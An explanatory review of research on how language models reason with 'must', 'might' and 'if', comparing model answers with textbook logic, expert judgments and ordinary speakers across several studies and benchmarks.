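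"Ann might be in Paris or Rome" seems to imply that she might be in Paris and that she might be in Rome. Linguists call this inference free choice. It has a narrow form, in which one "might" covers the whole "or" phrase, and a wide form with two separate "mights":

| Form | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ann might be in Paris or Rome: ◇(p or q) | ◇p and ◇q |
| Wide | Ann might be in Paris or she might be in Rome: ◇p or ◇q | ◇p and ◇q |

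Many speakers find both forms convincing, but neither is valid on the standard account. On that account, "Ann might be in Paris or Rome" is true if she is in Paris in one open possibility, even if nobody thinks she could be in Rome. Adding free choice to the standard account without other changes would lead to absurd conclusions. If Ann might be in Paris, then on the standard account she might be in Paris or on the moon, and free choice would then imply that she might be on the moon.

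Many models in the 2024 study accepted the narrow form and rejected the wide one, as some linguists do. But most of the models also accepted that the two premises, ◇(p or q) and ◇p or ◇q, are equivalent. Accepting both the narrow form and the equivalence commits a model to the wide form, because the wide form's premise can be turned into the narrow form's, and the conclusion then follows. The linguists can avoid this by denying the equivalence. Holliday and colleagues say only that this combination of answers threatens inconsistency, and they do not report how many models gave all three.

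### Is overgeneralization the explanation?

Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize, accepting a pattern for all sentences because it holds for simple ones. The best evidence is the difference between the "not must" and "might not" versions. "Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden; it's not the case that he must be in the garden" has the exact form "X or Y; not Y". Replacing the denial with "he might not be in the garden" removes that form, although the models treat the two sentences as equivalent elsewhere. A bias toward answering "yes" cannot explain why a model accepts one version and rejects the other.

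The basketball case fits too, since it has the form of modus ponens. These exceptions are also probably rare in training data, because only a few papers in philosophy and logic discuss them. McGee blamed logicians for the same mistake, an "overly hasty generalization" from conditionals that contain no other conditionals. Models may even have learned the unrestricted rules directly from logic textbooks instead of making the generalization themselves.

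Overgeneralization might also explain the answers about free choice, although the authors do not apply it there. The wide form, unlike the narrow one, looks like "X or Y; so X and Y", which is an obvious fallacy for simple sentences. But overgeneralization does not explain why almost all the models split "must" across "or" and merged two "mights", since neither fallacy has the form of a valid pattern for simple sentences.

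The main result may also have another explanation. A model could reject the "might not" version simply because the conclusion, "Fido is inside", sounds too definite after the tentative "might not". Hasan and colleagues favor a similar explanation for their own results with "probably", and conclude that much of what looks like reasoning is a response to surface features of the question.

One way to separate these explanations is to test models on a valid argument that moves from a tentative premise to a definite conclusion, such as "If Sue might not be coming, Mary is upset. Sue might not be coming. So Mary is upset." A model that rejects arguments because "might" sounds tentative should reject this one, while a model that follows the form of modus ponens should accept it. Another way is to keep the form of the "not must" version but replace "must" with "it is certain that". To show that the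 habit comes from simple examples in training, researchers would also need to train models on different mixtures of simple and modal arguments and compare the results.

*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) offers a useful design for such tests. It pairs modal problems that have the same premises and proposed conclusion but different stated assumptions, for example about which worlds are possible from which others. The conclusion follows under only one set of assumptions, so a model that responds only to the form of the argument must get one of the two problems wrong.

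When asked to answer directly, four of the five recent models scored below a baseline that uses only the stated assumptions and ignores the argument. But switching on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the same prompts from 4.4% to 88.1%. These problems are about explicitly defined logics, not the everyday meanings of "must" and "might". Still, the size of the change suggests that a pattern in a model's immediate answers may largely disappear when the model reasons first.

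## Whose standard counts: textbook logic, experts or ordinary speakers

Holliday and colleagues graded models' answers against experts' published judgments. Other researchers use textbook logic or the answers of ordinary speakers as the standard. The same response can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

The 2024 paper by Holliday and colleagues criticizes one such test, *LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by name. Wan, Wang and colleagues generated yes-or-no questions from 34 rules of classical logic, which they regard as covering all correct reasoning. They put 5,200 questions to six models, whose accuracy ranged from 78% to 98%. Holliday and colleagues object that tests of this kind treat "if" as the material conditional, so a model can lose marks for understanding English correctly. They call this a "serious blindspot" in much of the research on both people and language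 models.

Some of the 34 rules, such as modus ponens, are valid on either reading of "if", so the objection does not undermine every score. The objection may matter more for training. Wan and colleagues also used their questions as worked examples and training data, and with this help GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92% to 97%. Any question whose answer depends on the material conditional would train a model to give "if" a meaning it does not have in English.

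### Why "if" is not the material conditional

Holliday and colleagues give an argument about a fair coin. Suppose Ann may or may not flip it. The chance that it will land heads if she flips it is 50%, however likely she is to flip it. But the material conditional "If Ann flips the coin, it will land heads" is true whenever she doesn't flip it, so its probability depends on what she is likely to do:

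probability = 1 − ½ × (chance that Ann flips the coin)

If Ann is as likely to flip the coin as not, the material conditional has a probability of 75%. If there is only a 10% chance that she will flip it, the probability rises to 95%. On this reading, learning that Ann probably won't flip the coin would make it almost certain that the coin will land heads if she flips it, which is absurd.

Defenders of the material reading often reply that a conditional with a false first part is true but misleading to say. This could explain why nobody asserts such conditionals, but not why 50% seems the right answer when someone asks how likely the conditional is.

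A second argument uses the sentence "No student will fail if she studies hard". On the material reading, this means that "if she studies hard, she will fail" is true of no student. But the material conditional is true of every student who doesn't study hard, so the sentence would imply that every student will study hard, which it obviously doesn't.

### Rain and wet matches

The material reading also validates some inferences that people reject. One is contraposition, the step from "if p, then q" to "if not q, then not p". "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" may be true in a place where it only ever drizzles. Contraposition turns it into "If it's raining hard, it's not raining", which cannot be right.

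As material conditionals, the two sentences are equivalent, because each is false only when it is raining hard. On the possible-worlds account, the premise is true because it only drizzles in the closest worlds where it rains, but the conclusion is false because it is raining in all the closest worlds where it rains hard.

Contraposition looks much like modus tollens, which experts accept for simple sentences, but modus tollens has a second premise about what is actually the case. Here that premise would be "It's raining hard", and if that is true, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" is false. The two premises are never both true, so the example is not a counterexample to modus tollens.

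Antecedent strengthening is the step from "if p, then q" to "if p and r, then q". For example, "If you strike this match, it will light" would imply "If you soak this match in water and strike it, it will light". The step is valid on the material reading, because if you struck a soaked match and it didn't light, the premise would be false too. On the possible-worlds account, the premise is about the closest worlds where you strike the match, and in those the match is dry, so the step is invalid. Both examples go back to Robert Stalnaker.

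The models of 2023 and 2024 largely rejected both patterns, as people do. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the models do not interpret "if" as the material conditional, and that a test based on that interpretation would have wrongly marked their answers as mistakes.

The researchers wrote some of the questions, such as the one about the soaked match, to bring out the failure of the inference, so a model could answer "no" based only on the fact that wet matches don't light. These answers show that the models did not apply the material conditional mechanically, but they don't show that the models would reject the same inference patterns when the conclusion sounds plausible.

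### Do reasoning models prefer textbook logic?

Reasoning models seem to behave differently. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compiled 200 questions, 20 for each of ten patterns. They labelled each pattern by whether people would accept it in everyday reasoning and by whether it is valid in standard formal logic. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the candidate questions, and annotators trained in logic chose the best. Models could answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

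The researchers tested four reasoning models with openly available weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the reasoning versions of OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 30B. They compared these with the ordinary versions of OLMo and Qwen3 and with Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that matched the everyday verdict, averaged over the models in each group.

| Inference | Everyday verdict | Textbook verdict | Reasoning models | Other models, with chain-of-thought |
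|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Modus tollens | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| It's raining. So it's raining and it's cold. | No | No | 100% | 88.3% |
| It must be raining or snowing. So it must be raining. | No | No | 100% | 90.0% |
| Not A. So if A, then B. | No | Yes | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | No | Yes | 12.5% | 50.0% |
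| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Yes | No | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing. So it might be raining. | Yes | No | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train. So you may also not take it. | Yes | No | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | Yes | No | 2.5% | 41.7% |

The reasoning models made no mistakes where the two verdicts agree. Where the verdicts differ, their answers usually matched the textbook verdict, and the models almost always accepted "Not A. So if A, then B".

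That inference is valid only when "if" is read as the material conditional, and at least one model explicitly read it that way. The premise was that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, and the conclusion was that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. Qwen3's reasoning version rewrote "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q" and answered "yes". The example is not ideal because the conclusion is plausible anyway, since the tower's location doesn't affect where Socrates was born. Ending the conclusion with "Socrates was born in Japan" would have made the test clearer.

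In both the OLMo and Qwen3 pairs, the ordinary and reasoning versions started from the same base model, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of training for reasoning. On the two patterns that are valid only in textbook logic, Qwen3's ordinary version matched the everyday verdict 66.7% of the time and its reasoning version 2.5%. For OLMo, the figures were 42.5% and 22.5%. Training for reasoning therefore probably moved the models' answers closer to textbook logic.

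Ozeki and colleagues call this preference formalist bias. They measure it only on the 120 questions where the verdicts differ:

formalist bias = share of answers matching the textbook − share matching the everyday verdict

A model that always follows the textbook scores 1, and one that always follows everyday reasoning scores −1. An answer of "undetermined" matches neither verdict and counts as 0. For example, gpt-oss-120b followed the textbook on 83.9% of these questions and everyday reasoning on 8.9%, so it scores 0.75.

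The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt. One version asked for everyday intuitive judgment, another asked for strict formal logic, and a third told the model to decide which style of reasoning was more appropriate.

| Model | No added instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
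| OLMo 3.1, reasoning | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1, ordinary | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3, ordinary | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give only limited control, because most models can follow formal logic almost perfectly on request but none gets close to −1 when asked for everyday judgment. The final scores support this, but the scores of all four reasoning models shifted more when they were asked for everyday judgment than when they were asked for formal logic. Qwen3's reasoning version shifted by almost a full point on a two-point scale. These models evidently have some grasp of everyday reasoning and don't use it by default. The default question was whether one statement "follows from" another, which a model could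 reasonably interpret as a request for formal logic.

A high formalist bias score can reflect correct answers as well as errors, because the score treats both alike. On "Not A. So if A, then B", most experts side with ordinary speakers against the textbook, so the reasoning models were wrong. But on "It might be raining. So it might not be raining", linguists commonly hold that the speaker only suggests the conclusion, which is not part of the sentence's meaning. By the strict standard of the 2024 study, the inference is therefore invalid, and the reasoning models were right to reject it.

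The test also provides little evidence about whether newer models still make the mistakes models made in 2024. Apart from modus ponens and modus tollens, the only earlier pattern it closely matches is free choice with "might". "It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining" resembles the 2024 fallacy of splitting "must" across "or", but that fallacy has the conclusion "it must be raining or it must be snowing". A model can easily reject the first conclusion because nothing favors rain over snow, and still accept the second because it mentions both.

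The researchers did not test leading closed models, such as Claude and Gemini. They took the everyday verdicts from the literature and acknowledge that nobody has checked their individual questions against human judgments on a large scale.

### What people actually answer

The 2024 study has the same gap, since it included no human subjects. Holliday and colleagues point out that ordinary people might also make mistakes, which could be similar to the models' mistakes or different.

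Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, compared people and models on the same questions. The questions covered disjunctive syllogism, modus ponens, modus tollens and matching fallacies, using sentences about people doing unrelated things, such as "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book". Each pattern appeared plain, with "it's certain that" and with "it's possible that", which made 24 forms. Filling each form with 1,000 sets of names and activities gave 24,000 questions.

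They collected 710 yes-or-no responses from adults fluent in English, only about 30 per form. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a random sample of 2,000 questions.

| Pattern | People | o1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 90.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | 69.1% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Modus tollens | 62.8% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| p or q; p; so not q (a fallacy) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 66.1% |
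| Denying the antecedent | 41.1% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Affirming the consequent | 22.5% | 100% | 99.1% |
| All questions | 59.5% | 92.6% | 85.9% |

People accepted affirming the consequent more than three quarters of the time. If ordinary speakers' answers set the standard, this textbook fallacy would count as good reasoning, and o1 would be wrong to reject it. But people were told to respond quickly as well as accurately, so some of these answers may be slips that they would correct on reflection. Experts' reports about what people are inclined to infer usually concern more careful judgments.

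The answer key for some of the certainty questions is also doubtful. Wang and Shi express "not certain that Jane is watching a show" as "uncertain whether Jane is watching a show", but the second phrase also rules out being certain that she isn't. The premises of their modus tollens question are that if it's uncertain whether Jane is watching a show, then John is certainly reading a book, and that it's uncertain whether John is reading one.

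It follows that there is no uncertainty about whether Jane is watching a show. But it could be certain that she isn't, so it does not follow that she certainly is, although the answer key marks "yes" as correct. This may explain part of the gap between o1's 77.3% on certainty questions and its 100% on the plain and "possible" versions.

The test covers five of the eleven uncontroversial patterns from 2024 and none of the disputed ones. Its "certain" version of disjunctive syllogism puts "certain" in both halves of the "or" sentence, so it lacks the mix of plain and modal sentences that makes the Fido argument troublesome.

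Wang and Shi warn that common sense can add a premise to the Fido questions and so may affect the answer. The premise is that a dog who isn't inside must be outside. The warning is sensible for some patterns, but even with this premise, "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" does not show that Fido is inside.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) used a larger human sample in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each person saw one of three lists of questions and each model saw all three, so in each language the 25 models gave about as many answers as the 76 to 81 people.

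The important questions were of two kinds. In one, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and Paul has not mowed it. The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. In the other, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John is not hungry. The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

People gave the expected "no" to questions like the one about the lawn more than 88% of the time, because they took Mary to mean that Paul would get the money only if he mowed. For questions like the one about pizza, the expected answer was "yes", since John's appetite has no effect on what is in the oven, and people gave that answer 57% of the time.

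No group of models reproduced this contrast well. Morosi and colleagues describe twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as following the truth table of the material conditional. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, read "if" as "if and only if" everywhere. Llama matched the expected answer on 97.2% of the lawn-type items and 16.7% of the pizza-type items. The researchers conclude that models handle literal meaning well but fail to use context as people do.

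Yet reaching the expected "no" about Paul's money closely resembles denying the antecedent, which the 2024 study treats as a fallacy. A model that refuses to draw such a conclusion would be marked right in the 2024 study and wrong on the question about Paul. The questions differ, though, since "based on what Mary says" calls for a judgment about what she meant, while "can we infer" is a question about logic.

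The scoring makes the low results hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expected answer on 11.1% of the lawn type and 2.8% of the pizza type. It probably usually replied that Mary's statement doesn't settle the question, which is correct in strict logic for both types, and the researchers counted this as a mismatch. If it had answered "yes" or "no" every time, it would usually have said that Paul got the money and that there was no pizza, which is hard to believe.

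Morosi and colleagues found no reliable difference between reasoning models and others, but Ozeki and colleagues did. The comparison by Morosi and colleagues is weaker because they misclassified GPT-4o mini as a reasoning model.

Their questions contain no modals. Neither human study covers contraposition, antecedent strengthening, McGee's case or the arguments that mix plain sentences with "must". For all of these, comparisons between models and people still rely on experts' reports of human judgments.

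### Stating the logic in advance

Researchers can avoid the dispute about English by telling a model which logic to use. Andrieu and Sileo did this with pairs of problems that differ in one rule. In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding in the current world. The conclusion is that every world accessible from the current one has access to some world where both are true.

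If accessibility always works in both directions, the conclusion follows, because one can always return to the current world. It does not follow if the rule is instead that two steps of accessibility can always be combined into one, since there may be no way back.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both problems correctly. Random answers would score 25%. Since each rule is paired equally often with "yes" and "no", a model that looked only at the rule would score at most 50%.

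Without a reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0% on the 160 pairs balanced in this way, and the other four models scored between 2.5% and 25.0%. Much of Claude Sonnet 5's shortfall was due to formatting, since it got 89.7% of the pairs right when both its answers were readable. Reasoning before answering made a large difference, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a broader set of 400 pairs about accessibility, it raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 18.2% to 63.7%.

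When the researchers left out the rules about accessibility, different models' answers best fit different standard logics, so a model's default logic is not a neutral standard either. The test doesn't compare models with humans, because it measures how well models follow stated rules rather than how people naturally reason.

Another approach is to have a language model translate each English argument into formulas, then use a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, to check whether the argument is valid. Holliday and colleagues argue that this would not automatically solve their problems because, as far as they know, provers have no built-in treatment of the meanings in question, and experts still disagree about some of those meanings.

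The lack of built-in support is the smaller obstacle. Andrieu and Sileo translated the modal problems into a richer logic that two existing provers, Vampire and Leo-III, could handle, then used the provers' results as their answer key. AI systems are also now clearly capable of formal proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

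But a prover's result depends on which account of "must" and "or" it uses. The Fido argument would be valid under the standard account and invalid under Holliday and Mandelkern's logic. Each result would be correct within its own logic, but neither would settle which logic describes English.
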